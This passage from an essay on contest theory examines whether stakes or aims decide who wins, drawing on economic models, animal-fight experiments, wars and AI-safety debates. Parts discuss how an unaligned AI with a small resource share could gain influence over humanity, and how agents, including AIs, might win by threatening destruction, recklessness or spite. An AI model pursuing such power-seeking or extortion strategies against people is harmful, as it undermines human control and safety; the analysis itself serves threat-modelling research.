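Agents with very different aims may therefore have the same stake. If the prize is a million dollars and the cost of competing is also in dollars, a charity that would spend the money on mosquito nets and an owner who would spend it on yachts face the same ratio of prize to cost. How much either of them cares about nets or yachts makes no difference, because caring more raises the value of the dollars they might win and the dollars they have to spend in the same proportion. The exception is an agent for whom additional money becomes less useful, such as an owner who only wants a comfortable retirement.

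A difference in stakes also stops affecting the contest when the winner can sell the prize. Suppose the charity and the firm compete in a Tullock contest, and both know that if the firm wins, it will sell the patent to the charity for 1.5. Winning is then worth 1.5 to the firm. The charity values the patent at 2 and gets it either way, but winning saves it the price, so winning is also worth 1.5 to the charity. Each spends 0.375 and has an even chance of winning, so the charity has to buy the patent half the time. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues explain that the possibility of trade removes the difference in motivation from the contest, while bargaining skill still affects the price.

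An agent's cost of effort may depend on its past motivation. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) models contests in which each side can prepare in advance, for example by training an army or hiring lawyers, which makes later effort cheaper. An agent that has cared about winning for ten years may therefore look more capable today. If we call it equally matched with a rival that has only just started to care, we count part of its past motivation as capability.

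Schaller and Skaperdas also summarise three laboratory experiments on whether inequality makes people fight instead of settling. All three varied the players' strength, not the value of the prize.

Sieberg and colleagues (2013) had two players take turns making offers, and if they failed to agree, each had a fixed and possibly different chance of winning. They fought more often than theory predicted, but greater inequality did not make them fight more. Kimbrough and colleagues (2014) let players settle by a random draw instead of bargaining, and each player's chance of winning a fight depended partly on what the players did. Greater inequality led to somewhat more fighting, though less than predicted. Herbst and colleagues (2017) compared settlements the experimenters fixed with settlements the players bargained over, and found that inequality led to more fighting only when the players bargained.

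These results give some reason to doubt that people respond to an unequal contest as precisely as the models require. They don't test the predictions of two thirds, three quarters and one third, because that would mean giving the players prizes of different value and measuring how hard each one tried.

### When effort has no other use

In these models, an agent would rather win with less effort. Suppose instead that the charity and the firm have equal grants that they can spend only on this drug and can't keep. Both will spend the full amount. Each then has an even chance of winning in both the Tullock contest and the all-pay auction, whether the charity values the patent at 2 or at 2,000. How much each side values the prize affects the result only if the side that values it less would rather put its effort to some other use.

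Even then, the keener side has an advantage only if it can put in more effort than its rival wants to. If the charity and the firm can each spend at most 0.2 in the Tullock contest, both will spend it all, because without the limit they would have spent 0.44 and 0.22. Their chances are even again. With a limit of 0.3, the charity spends 0.3, the firm spends about 0.25, and the charity wins 55% of the time. Two poor rivals who badly want the same thing may therefore be evenly matched even if one wants it much more. According to *Resource inequality in the war of attrition*, a key measure of strength in a war of attrition between sides with limited resources is how much longer one can fight than the other.

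Agents competing for long-run influence usually have other uses for their resources. paulfchristiano considers what happens if the unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99% on it. He says it wouldn't be surprising if the AI ended up with 10% of the influence. If influence is proportional to spending, the AI gets about 9%, because it spends 1% of the world's resources and humans spend 9.9%.

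If we divide the humans into 99 groups, each as capable as the AI, each group ends up with about 0.9% of the influence, a tenth of what the AI gets. This comparison doesn't assume that the AI is cleverer or has a better plan. If the AI were competing with only one such group, it would get 91%.

paulfchristiano replies that this may be a "one-time advantage". He suggests counting only the part of each agent's preferences that is about the long term. On this view, humans enter the contest with 9.9 units instead of 99, and from then on they can copy the AI's strategies as before. He adds that a majority might recover even this loss, for example by taxing those who save.

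Wei Dai calls the reply too glib. He argues that if humans would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term, a single loss of this size could deprive them of much of the future's potential value. He also isn't sure the advantage would occur only once. paulfchristiano replies that he also worries about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future.

Whether the advantage occurs only once depends on how humans spend the other nine tenths. Suppose resources grow by 5% a year if their owner reinvests all the income. If humans put a tenth of their resources into a fund that reinvests everything, the fund and the AI's resources grow equally fast, and the AI's share stays at 9%. But if humans keep all their resources and spend nine tenths of their income each year, their resources grow by only 0.5% a year. The AI's still grow by 5%, so it catches up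 with all of humanity after about 105 years. If the two sides had started out equal, the AI would have about nine times as much as humanity after fifty years.

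## Evidence from animal fights and from wars

In most of the contest models, the side that values the prize more has the advantage, at least when its rival knows this. The laboratory experiments that Schaller and Skaperdas summarised didn't test this prediction, but biologists have come closer to testing it. They can match two animals for size, arrange for one to need the prize more, and record which one gets it.

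### Fighting ability and the value of the prize

In 1974 the biologist Geoff Parker introduced the term *resource-holding potential* for an animal's fighting ability, which we have been calling capability. It covers body size, weapons, energy reserves and advantages of position, such as a better posture in a fight between insects. The traits that matter depend on the environment and on what the animals are fighting over (Allen, *Resource Holding Potential*, 2017). In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), Maynard Smith and Parker separated fighting ability from what each animal stands to gain by winning or lose by retreating. The value of the prize to each animal is its stake.

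Two animals of the same species and size are probably the nearest thing in nature to rivals who differ only in motivation, but even they are not exactly equal. Burciaga and Alcaraz (2024), in *Choosing a bigger opponent*, cite evidence that in one crayfish species, an animal only 3% larger than its opponent wins 80% of its fights. They add that animals that look alike can differ in muscle strength and metabolism.

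These fights also say little about aims. Both animals want the same food, shelter or mate, so what the studies test is the stake.

### Fights between near equals

O'Connor, Reddon and colleagues (2015), in *Motivation but not body size influences territorial contest dynamics*, staged fights between wild cichlid fish in Lake Tanganyika. Divers caught a breeding male, kept him in a bucket near his territory for about 4.5 or 20 hours, and then released him on the territory. By then, another male had usually taken it over. Of 77 attempts, 32 led to a fight. The former residents were on average only 1% longer than the usurpers, and the size difference did not predict who won.

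The stakes did affect how the fish fought. Usurpers attacked more and fights lasted longer after the longer removal, when usurpers had probably held the territory for longer. Former residents with only one territory attacked more than those with another to go back to. But neither the length of the removal nor the number of territories predicted the winner. Usurpers won 9 of 11 fights after a long removal and 15 of 21 after a short one. The difference is in the expected direction but far too small to mean much in so few fights.

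Only the aggression of the two fish during the fight predicted the result. But a fish that is already losing may stop attacking, which weakens this as evidence for motivation. The researchers excluded another 32 cases in which the former resident fled without fighting, because being caught and confined might have frightened it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an animal fights harder when it has more at stake, but leaves open whether that extra effort makes it win.

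Experiments on other species provide more direct evidence. O'Connor and colleagues cite experiments in which hungry insects and birds were more likely to win food from well-fed rivals, and male crickets that had not mated recently were more likely to win fights over females.

Burciaga and Alcaraz let hermit crabs choose their own opponents. These crabs live in empty snail shells, and one crab can evict another by repeatedly knocking its own shell against its rival's. The researchers put 300 crabs into a tank, 50 at a time, and recorded 54 fights between males. About 80% of the attackers chose a rival within 10% of their own mass. Attackers were more likely to win if the other shell would fit them better than their own. Surprisingly, they were also more likely to win if they were smaller than their opponents.

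A possible explanation is that larger crabs have roomier shells, so a small attacker has more to gain. But in the statistical analysis, the gain in fit did not account for the small attackers' success. An attacker also counts as losing whenever it gives up, so some losers may have stopped wanting the other shell after inspecting it and finding it too small.

The defenders' results are harder to reconcile with the theory. On an index where 1 is a crab's preferred shell size, successful attackers improved their fit by 0.16 on average, but the fit of the larger defenders they evicted worsened by 0.26. By this measure, the defenders had more at stake and still lost. A defender spends the fight withdrawn into its shell, so it may not know how badly the attacker's shell would fit.

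Groups of animals can also differ in how much they need a prize. Brown, Steinitz and Emery Thompson (2022), in *Wins and losses in intergroup conflicts reflect energy balance in red-tailed monkeys*, followed six groups of monkeys in Uganda and recorded 83 encounters between neighbouring groups, which fight over feeding sites. They estimated how well fed the monkeys were by measuring a by-product of insulin production in their urine. On the day of an encounter, the by-product was below the group's usual level in winners and above it in losers, a gap of about 13 percentage points. In the half hour beforehand, the winners had travelled 68 metres on average and the losers 36, which suggests that the winners had just arrived while the losers had already eaten.

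The hungry groups' wins are some evidence that need can win a fight, since hunger should make a group weaker, if it affects its strength at all. But the analysis didn't control for group size. Monkeys in large groups may be hungrier because they compete with one another for food, so the hungry groups may have won through numbers. These monkeys also had little to lose from defeat, and 39 of the 83 encounters had no winner.

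In burying beetles, need seems to make no difference to who wins. Males fight over the bodies of small animals, such as mice, on which they breed. An old male has fewer chances left to breed, so in theory he should value a carcass more than a young male does. *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle* (Lee, Head and colleagues, 2013) paired 120 young and old males with randomly chosen opponents and analysed the 73 that completed two contests with clear results. Larger beetles won more often, and age had no detectable effect. The results were similar among pairs whose widths differed by less than half a millimetre.

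However, the old males didn't fight more aggressively than the young ones either. They may not have wanted the carcass more than the young males did, even though the theory predicts they would. If so, the experiment never created a difference in motivation, and it can't show whether such a difference would have mattered.

### Why residents win

An animal that already holds a territory usually beats an intruder of the same size. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) lists examples from sea urchins to mammals. This could be the best evidence that motivation decides contests between equals, because a resident that leaves would lose the benefit of the time it has often spent exploring its territory and settling boundaries with its neighbours.

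Residents could also win for reasons other than motivation. Stronger animals may be more likely to become residents, or holding a territory may make an animal stronger, as when a butterfly warms up in the patch of sunlight it is defending. In either case, the resident would win because it is more capable. Residents may instead win by convention, much as drivers keep to one side of the road.

Maynard Smith and Parker showed how such a convention could last even if ownership affected neither an animal's strength nor what it had at stake. Suppose a territory is worth 1 and a serious injury is worth −4. Each animal can either escalate the fight or only display, retreating if its opponent escalates. If both escalate, each has an even chance of winning or being injured. If both display, each has an even chance of getting the territory.

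When the animals ignore ownership, the stable rule is to escalate with a probability equal to the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury, which is one in four. Each animal then gains an average of 0.375 per contest. If owners always escalate and intruders always retreat, neither animal is injured, and an animal that is the owner half the time gains an average of 0.5. An intruder that escalates anyway has to fight the owner, and loses an average of 1.5.

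In this model, the opposite convention, with owners retreating, is equally stable. Kokko and colleagues tried to explain why it doesn't seem to occur in nature. In their model, the animals' behaviour can change the value of a territory, which falls when owners face frequent challenges. A population that starts with no respect for ownership is then most likely to evolve complete or partial respect. Under partial respect, owners always defend their territories and intruders sometimes challenge them.

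Speckled wood butterflies once seemed to settle contests purely by convention. According to *Game theory in biology*, a researcher netted males that were holding patches of sunlight and released each male once another had taken its place. The new owner won every time, even though the other male had owned the patch shortly before. But later observers found that when an owner left for a while and another male moved in, the previous owner usually took the patch back after a contest in the air.

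Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012), in *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, tried to separate the explanations with 24 male tawny dragons, a kind of Australian lizard. They staged 60 contests, 12 of each of five types, varying the lizards' relative size and whether one was at home. Residents won more often than intruders of the same size, and small residents usually beat larger intruders. Every lizard fought some contests at home and some away, so residents can't have won because they were better individuals.

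The researchers also rejected the idea of a convention because contests often escalated to wrestling. This is not a strong reason, since their paper reports that most contests ended without physical fighting, and we would expect some fights even if the animals partly respected ownership. The two remaining explanations are that residents valued the territory more or that they knew the ground better, which is an advantage of position.

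Another problem is that the researchers counted the lizard with the higher aggression score as the winner in their statistical analysis. If being at home makes a lizard display more, it will tend to win by this measure whether or not it could have kept the territory.

### Contests between two owners

A different design avoids some of these difficulties. McCallum, Gulas and Balshine (2017), in *Accurate resource assessment requires experience in a territorial fish*, explain that researchers can give each animal a resource of its own before the two meet. Both animals are then owners, so a convention that favours owners can't decide between them. They have also had the same time to learn what the resource is worth. The researchers can then change its value and observe the effect.

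*Subjective and objective components of resource value additively increase aggression* (Stockermans and Hardy, 2013) reports 79 contests with this design between female parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs on moth larvae. Each wasp had a larva, and the two wasps in a pair were nearly equal in weight, age and the size of their larvae. The larvae weighed about 29 milligrams in some pairs and about 53 in others. The wasps, which typically live ten days, were one or two days old in some pairs and five to seven in others. Older wasps should value a larva more because they are less likely to find another.

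Pairs with larger larvae were more aggressive, and so were older pairs. Age accounted for about 43% of the variation in aggression, and larva size for about 9%. Since the stakes were higher for both wasps at once, this fits the Tullock model's prediction that two equally keen rivals will both try harder. The study doesn't show what happens when only one wasp is keener, and it measured aggression, not who won. For two other species of parasitoid wasp, Stockermans and Hardy cite earlier findings that the outcome depended mainly on how much each female valued the host, which in turn depended on how mature her eggs were.

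In their own experiments, McCallum and colleagues found that a higher stake affects a contest only if the animals know about it. They studied round gobies, small fish that prefer an enclosed shelter to an open one. In 23 contests between gobies that had used neither shelter, the fish fought equally hard for both. In another 53, the fish first spent a day with one type of shelter. Fish that had spent the day with an enclosed shelter and then fought over one started sooner and attacked more than fish that had spent it with an open shelter and fought over that type. When the researchers switched the shelter just before the fight, the fish didn't fully adjust to the value of the new one.

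McCallum and colleagues also describe an experiment in which brown trout that had held a territory for four days were more likely to beat intruders of the same size than trout that had held the same territory for two. This is evidence against the idea that residents win purely by convention, since both groups would then have won equally often. But the four-day residents may have fought harder because they had more at stake, or they may have benefited from two more days of learning the ground, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

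### Overestimating the prize

If caring more about a prize helps an animal win it, natural selection might favour animals that overvalue prizes. *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* (Dugatkin and Dugatkin, 2011) tested this in a computer simulation. Simulated animals met their neighbours on a grid and competed for food items worth between 0 and 100 units. An animal was willing to fight if it believed the item was worth more than 50. Some animals judged the value correctly, while others overestimated or underestimated it, either always or only when hungry or full.

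The simulation compared seven such strategies in 360 runs. Animals that always overestimated the food took over the whole population in 269 runs, and animals that overestimated it only when hungry did so in the other 91. In a second test, the successful strategy started at 1% of a population of animals that estimated the food accurately, and it took over in at least three of the ten runs under every set of conditions.

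The rules of the simulation explain much of this success. If one animal was willing to fight and the other wasn't, the willing one got 75% of the food and the other got none. If an item is worth 40, an accurate animal won't fight for it, but an animal that believes it is worth 60 will, and gets 30 units without a fight. Two accurate animals would have shared the item and got 20 each. The accurate animals did worse partly because a poor rule made them give up every item worth less than 50, even when another animal was about to take it. An animal that lost a fight also lost some food and had a lower chance of winning later fights, but backing down from a willing opponent lowered that chance too, and no animal was ever seriously injured.

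Under different rules, overestimating the prize can leave a contestant worse off. Suppose that the firm and the charity both value the patent at 1 and compete in a Tullock contest. Each spends 0.25, has an even chance of winning and gains 0.25 on average. If the firm mistakenly believes that the patent is worth 2, and the charity knows this, the firm wins two times in three, but its extra spending reduces its true average gain to 0.22.

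### Stakes in unequal wars

Wars are a different kind of evidence, because the two sides are seldom equal. They may show whether a higher stake can make up for less strength.

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, published in 1975, the political scientist Andrew Mack argued that greater motivation can decide a war, even against a stronger opponent. He wanted to explain how France had lost Algeria and the United States had failed in Vietnam. The insurgents in these wars couldn't invade the stronger country, so its survival was never at risk, while their own cause depended entirely on the result. The stronger country fought a limited war, which its government and voters weighed against their other priorities. According to Mack, the insurgents could win without a battlefield victory if they avoided a decisive defeat and kept inflicting losses until political support for the war collapsed in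 the stronger country. As in a war of attrition, the side that cared more could win by lasting longer.

Mack argues that the stronger side has less at stake because its opponent is too weak to threaten it. Two equally strong countries can threaten each other equally, so neither has this reason to care less. His argument suggests that a higher stake can outweigh a large disadvantage in capability, but it doesn't imply that equals will usually have different stakes.

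Ivan Arreguín-Toft offered a rival explanation in *How the Weak Win Wars* in 2001. He examined nearly 200 wars since 1800 in which one side had at least five times the material power of the other. The stronger side won about 71%, but its success rate fell from 88% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 45% after 1950. The gap in power was large throughout, so Mack's theory doesn't easily explain the fall. Arreguín-Toft also doubted that strong countries necessarily see distant wars as unimportant, since their leaders may believe that one defeat will lead to many others.

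He argued that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when they used opposite kinds.

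These two explanations partly overlap. Guerrilla warfare usually works by making a war long, and a long war helps the weaker side only if the stronger one tires first. The strategy therefore gives the difference in stakes time to affect the outcome. A side that cares more may also be more willing to choose a strategy that exposes its own people to years of suffering.

Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) offers a third explanation, which is that strong countries fail mainly when their aims require the other side to cooperate. An army can seize territory or remove a government by force, but a government has to decide to change its policies, and a population has to decide to accept a new ruler. Military strength matters most for aims that can be achieved by force, while tolerance for losses matters more for aims that require cooperation. Strong countries are also more likely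 to underestimate the losses they will suffer in pursuing aims that require cooperation, and they may withdraw once those losses exceed what they had expected.

If Sullivan is right, what an agent wants can affect its chances even when the stakes are the same. A country that wants its neighbour's loyalty has a harder task than one with an equal army that wants only the neighbour's harbour, which it can simply take. The two countries are not really competing for the same prize, however.

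### Measuring the will to fight

Explanations based on resolve easily become circular. Someone who says North Vietnam won because it was more determined may have no evidence of its determination except that it kept fighting until it won. If it had surrendered in 1968, the same person could have said its resolve had broken. To test whether resolve affects outcomes, we need a measure of it from before the outcome is known.

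Ángel Gómez and colleagues tried to get one in *The Devoted Actor's Will to Fight and the Spiritual Dimension of Human Conflict* (2017). They interviewed a few dozen combatants in Iraq, including Kurdish fighters, Iraqi soldiers, members of Sunni Arab militias and captured Islamic State (ISIS) fighters. They then ran online studies with more than 6,000 people in Spain. They asked what sacrifices, such as dying or letting their families suffer, people would make for their group and its values.

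The people most willing to make these sacrifices felt at one with their group and treated its values as sacred, meaning that they refused to trade those values for material benefits. Some fighters said they would put such values before their own families. The combatants also considered spiritual strength more important than material strength, both for their own side and for its enemies.

The interviews took place near the front with people who had already risked their lives, so their answers mean more than those of people who have never faced a similar choice. But the sample was small and excluded fighters who had deserted or died. The study also measured willingness to fight, not success in fighting. The Islamic State's record is mixed evidence on whether willingness brings success. In 2014 it took Mosul from a much larger Iraqi force that fled. In 2017 many of its fighters stayed and died,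 but it still lost the city to Iraqi troops with American air support.

### Afghanistan and Ukraine

Governments have strong reasons to judge resolve correctly before a war, but two forecasts about Afghanistan in 2021 show how difficult this is. In June, American intelligence agencies reportedly estimated that the Afghan government could fall six to twelve months after US forces left. On 8 July, President Biden said 300,000 well-equipped Afghan troops faced about 75,000 Taliban fighters, and that a complete Taliban takeover was highly unlikely. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete.

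The next forecast was wrong in the other direction. In February 2022, American officials reportedly warned that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale Russian invasion. Ukrainian forces held the city, and by early April the Russian troops around it had withdrawn. Scott Berrier, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment.

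In both Afghanistan and Ukraine, forecasters had misjudged capability as well as the will to fight. Many of the 300,000 Afghan troops and police existed only on payrolls, and the air force depended on foreign contractors who were leaving. Around Kyiv, the Russian army ran short of supplies, while Ukraine had years of Western training and a growing stock of anti-tank weapons. Neither case shows what would have happened if the two sides had been equally capable.

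In Afghanistan, strength and will also affected each other. The US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction concluded in 2022 that the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors was the most important cause of the Afghan army's collapse. The withdrawal took away air support and maintenance, and it also convinced many soldiers that their side was going to lose. A soldier may care deeply about his government's survival and still see no point in dying for it if he expects it to fall whatever he does. In the payoff formula, the prize may be worth as much to him as before, but his effort now adds little to the chance of winning it. An observer who sees him stop fighting can't tell whether he cares less about the prize or has lost hope of winning it.

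## Threats, risk-taking and spite

In most of the contests discussed so far, someone won the prize. Some contests can also end in a disaster that ruins both sides, as when two countries destroy each other's cities over a border dispute. An agent in such a contest has to compare its rival's victory with the disaster, so it matters what the agent thinks of that victory.

### A dangerous button

Wei Dai, who doubted that humans could steal an AI's strategies, devised a small game that shows this. Two players, A and B, compete for something that at most one can win. A values its own win at 3, a win by B at 2, and a loss for both at 0. B values its own win at 3 and the other two outcomes at 0.

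A moves first and has three choices. It can surrender, which gives B the win. It can press a button, which creates a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Or it can pass the button to B, who then has the same choices. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

We can solve the game by starting from the end. If A passes, B expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing and nothing from surrendering, so B will press. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering 2. So A surrenders, and B always wins without anyone pressing the button.

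Now suppose A has the same preferences as B. Surrendering is worth nothing to A, and passing is also worth nothing because B would press. A therefore presses and wins 60% of the time, while B never wins. Only A's motive has changed, since the button, the order of moves and the players' abilities are the same as before.

The original A surrenders because it prefers B's victory to the disaster, which is a difference in aim rather than stakes. Winning instead of B is worth only 1 to the original A, while winning instead of A is worth 3 to B. But if A valued its own win at 1 and everything else at 0, it would still press, because a 60% chance of 1 is better than nothing.

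The result depends on how dangerous the button is. A will press only if the chance of success is above two thirds, because surrendering gives it 2 for certain. If A passes, B will press only if the chance is above one half. A therefore surrenders only when the chance is between one half and two thirds. Above two thirds, A presses despite its goodwill towards B. Below one half, both players pass and have an even chance. The order of moves also matters, since B would press immediately if it moved first, whatever A wanted.

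Goodwill makes A lose the contest only because B doesn't share it. If both players had A's preferences, both would pass, and each could expect 2.5. If both had B's preferences, whoever moved first could expect 1.8 and the other nothing.

### Is the long-run contest unit-sum?

Dai uses the game to argue against the strategy-stealing assumption. The players' values add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose, so the game isn't unit-sum, and Taylor's theorem doesn't apply to it. A could copy B's strategy of pressing whenever it gets the chance, but doesn't want to.

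The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replies that the contest over the long-run future may still be close to unit-sum. If people had almost completely solved the alignment problem of giving AI systems the goals people want them to have, he argues, those who care mostly about the far future would be dividing a nearly fixed stock of resources. He allows a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached.

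Dai answers that rivals could burn up many of those resources in a race to claim them, or destroy them in a war. Even without a war, some agents can threaten mutual destruction, and a more altruistic side can't make the same threat. He adds that the value of some resources, such as mass used to make black holes, may grow faster than their amount. If twice the mass is worth four times as much, two owners with half each together get only half the value a single owner would. Both would then rather toss a coin for everything than share it.

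Greenblatt expects the parties to avoid such waste by negotiating. Dai points out that negotiation is easy in his game too. Nobody takes a risk, no other outcome would be better for both players, and the more cautious player still loses. This seems a good answer, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works, so someone who recorded only the results would see a fixed prize changing hands and no disasters. Greenblatt's claim is more convincing for agents that can't destroy much of what they are competing for.

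Another participant in the discussion said that only two of paulfchristiano's eleven possible failures depend on the contest not being unit-sum, presumably the ones about threats and recklessness.

### Threats and recklessness

In the case about threats, paulfchristiano imagines that agents with one set of values make up 99% of the world and agents with another set make up 1%. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless the two sides split it equally.

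The majority can have reason to give in without being sure that the threat is real. If it refuses, it keeps 99% of the world if the minority is bluffing and nothing if it isn't. Giving up half the world is therefore better if the chance that the threat is real exceeds about 49.5%. A smaller demand can succeed with a less credible threat. The minority could double its share to 2% if the majority thought there was slightly more than a 1% chance that it would carry out the threat.

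The majority can't copy this, because it would be risking 99% of the world to gain the last 1%. paulfchristiano has no strong view about how serious the problem is. Two equal sides would each be risking one half to gain the other, so neither has less to lose. Whose threat is more believable then depends on how much each side minds destruction.

The same is true of brinkmanship, in which each side tries to win by raising the risk of a disaster that neither wants. An article on the History News Network describes two people at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump and drag the other along, but either can dance closer to the edge, which makes an accidental fall more likely. The one willing to take more risk wins, and it helps to seem "just a bit nuts".

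Suppose someone values making the other person give in at 1 and falling at −9. They should accept up to a 10% risk of falling rather than give in. Someone who minds falling less, and values it at −4, should accept up to 20%. If both know this, the first person has little reason to start dancing. In Dai's game, A will accept up to a one in three risk of disaster rather than surrender, and B will accept any risk short of certainty, so the button's 40% risk is too high for A but not for B.

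The economist Thomas Schelling concluded more generally that intelligence, wealth and strength are not always advantages in bargaining. In one of his examples, a man knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A sane man who could fake bloodshot eyes would presumably do just as well, because the advantage comes from convincing others that he is indifferent to disaster, and actually being indifferent is only one way to do that.

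Agents can also threaten things that only their rivals care about. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses a formal rule for settling disputes under which agents gain from such threats. If an agent has an option that it doesn't care about and its rival would pay $1,000 to avoid, the rule lets the agent demand $500 for not using it. Two equally capable agents may therefore have different bargaining power because one cares about more things that the other can damage.

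Limits can sometimes protect an agent from threats. *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”* quotes his remark that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim. If the charity's trustees would go to prison for paying a ransom, kidnappers have less reason to take its doctors.

Recklessness can help an agent even if it threatens nobody. As paulfchristiano notes, an agent that doesn't care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous strategies that a cautious rival has to avoid. He doesn't think this is a big problem, because causing extinction deliberately seems much easier than causing it by accident. Few people are trying to cause it, but he thinks there are enough of them that accidents are not the greater danger. He adds that this depends on current technology and that he could easily be wrong.

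That argument is about how likely extinction is, not about who wins if it doesn't happen. Suppose a reckless agent takes a gamble every decade that doubles its resources but has a 10% chance of destroying everyone. After five decades, there is a 59% chance that everyone is still alive. If so, the reckless agent has 32 times what it started with, and a cautious rival that started as its equal may be far behind.

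### Spite

A spiteful agent wants its rival to do badly as an end in itself. Suppose the firm and the charity both value the patent at 1 and compete in a Tullock contest, where each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The charity tries to maximise its own payoff, but the firm tries to maximise its own payoff minus the charity's.

Winning is now worth 2 to the firm, because it gains 1 and deprives the charity of 1. Its effort costs the same as before. It therefore behaves like the firm that mistakenly believed the patent was worth 2, with an effort of 4/9 against the charity's 2/9. It wins two-thirds of the time and has a real payoff of 2/9, while the charity's is 1/9. *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests* (Leininger, 2008) gives the same efforts and payoffs.

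| Contestants | First one's chance of winning | First one's real payoff | Second one's real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary against ordinary | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Spiteful against ordinary | 67% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Spiteful against spiteful | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Spite makes the firm win more often and earn twice as much as the charity, but the firm earns less than it would without spite. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the firm wanted to make money or to beat the charity.

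Spite can be profitable in other contests. In an all-pay auction, where the greater effort always wins, two ordinary rivals who both value the prize at 1 make no profit on average. A spiteful firm again behaves as if the prize were worth 2, so the charity stays out half the time. The firm wins three quarters of the contests and spends 0.5 on average, which leaves an average profit of 0.25 when the prize is counted at its actual value of 1.

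Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, study contests in which both sides care about each other's payoffs to the same degree. Mutual spite makes them spend more and lowers their combined real payoff, while mutual altruism does the opposite. If each values the other's gains half as much as its own, each side's real payoff in the basic contest rises from 0.25 to 0.375. Firms that own shares in each other may have a similar reason to hold back. Milchtaich and Zahojay warn that the effect can reverse in other games, such as some models of firms choosing how much to produce, where a small amount of mutual altruism leaves both worse off.

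Spite can also make threats more credible. Once a threat has failed, an ordinary agent usually has no reason to carry it out, because doing so would lower its own payoff. Clifton argues in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a spiteful agent loses less from conflict by its own standards, because it values the harm to its opponent. Suppose carrying out the threat would lower the agent's own payoff by 10 and the victim's by 30. The agent will want to do it if it values each unit of harm to the victim at more than a third of a unit of its own payoff.

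### How spite could evolve

Since spite lowers an agent's real payoff in a Tullock contest, we might expect natural selection to remove it. Leininger models this with individuals who inherit preferences, not fixed levels of effort. Individuals meet in random pairs, each chooses the effort that best satisfies its own preferences, and preferences that lead to higher real payoffs become more common.

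In an infinitely large population, the only stable preference is ordinary self-interest. In a population of *N* individuals, the stable preference is to value a rival's loss 1/(*N* − 1) as much as an equal gain of one's own. This weight is 1 with two individuals, which means full spite, and one hundredth with 101.

Population size matters because selection depends on how well an individual does compared with the others. Harming a rival improves one's position relative to that rival but not relative to anyone else. Suppose one fully spiteful individual joins a population of ordinary ones. It earns 2/9, or 0.222, per contest. The ordinary ones earn 1/9 when they meet it and 1/4 when they meet each other. If there are five individuals in all, the ordinary ones average 0.215, so spite spreads. With six, the averages are equal, and with seven, the spiteful individual earns less than the ordinary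 ones.

In *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (2003), Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov apply selection directly to behaviour. They find that the stable behaviour differs from what rational players would do, and that contestants may together spend more than the prize is worth. Under Leininger's formula, this can happen if extra effort makes more difference than in the basic contest. For example, if the model raises each side's effort to the power of 1.5, two individuals who make up the whole population each spend 0.75 on a prize worth 1.

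Leininger's model of preferences assumes that players who meet play the equilibrium for their actual preferences, so in effect each knows what the other wants. That is why the charity reduced its effort from 0.25 to 0.22 against a spiteful firm. If it couldn't tell that the firm was spiteful, it would keep its effort at 0.25. The firm would then raise its own effort to about 0.46 and win 65% of the time, for a real payoff of 0.19. If spite were hidden, a fully spiteful individual would have the advantage only in populations of up to three.

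In a very large population, hidden spite can't bring any advantage. A preference can do better than maximising the real payoff only if the rival notices it and acts differently. In the all-pay auction, the spiteful firm made a profit because the charity knew about its spite and often stayed out. If the charity took it for an ordinary rival, the firm would spend 1, win every time and make no profit.

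In Leininger's own model, knowing what a rival wants matters less to where evolution ends up, because selection on effort doesn't require that knowledge and still leads to the same level of effort as selection on preferences. Clifton suggests that AI training could create a similar pressure toward spite if it selects agents that do best relative to their opponents.

### Commitments and surrogate goals

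Clifton attributes costly conflict between rational agents mainly to three problems. The agents may hide their strength or willingness to fight, be unable to bind themselves to a settlement, or make incompatible demands. Verifiable commitments help with the second problem. For example, a country growing stronger could bind itself to compensate its neighbour, which would then have less reason to attack first.

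But commitments can also cause conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand. Clifton also warns that more credible commitments could lead agents to make more threats.

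Another approach is to make threats less harmful when someone carries them out. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, imagine that Bob uses an AI agent to run his business. His competitor Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could give his agent a *surrogate goal*, an additional goal meant to draw threats away from what he really cares about. For example, the agent might care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

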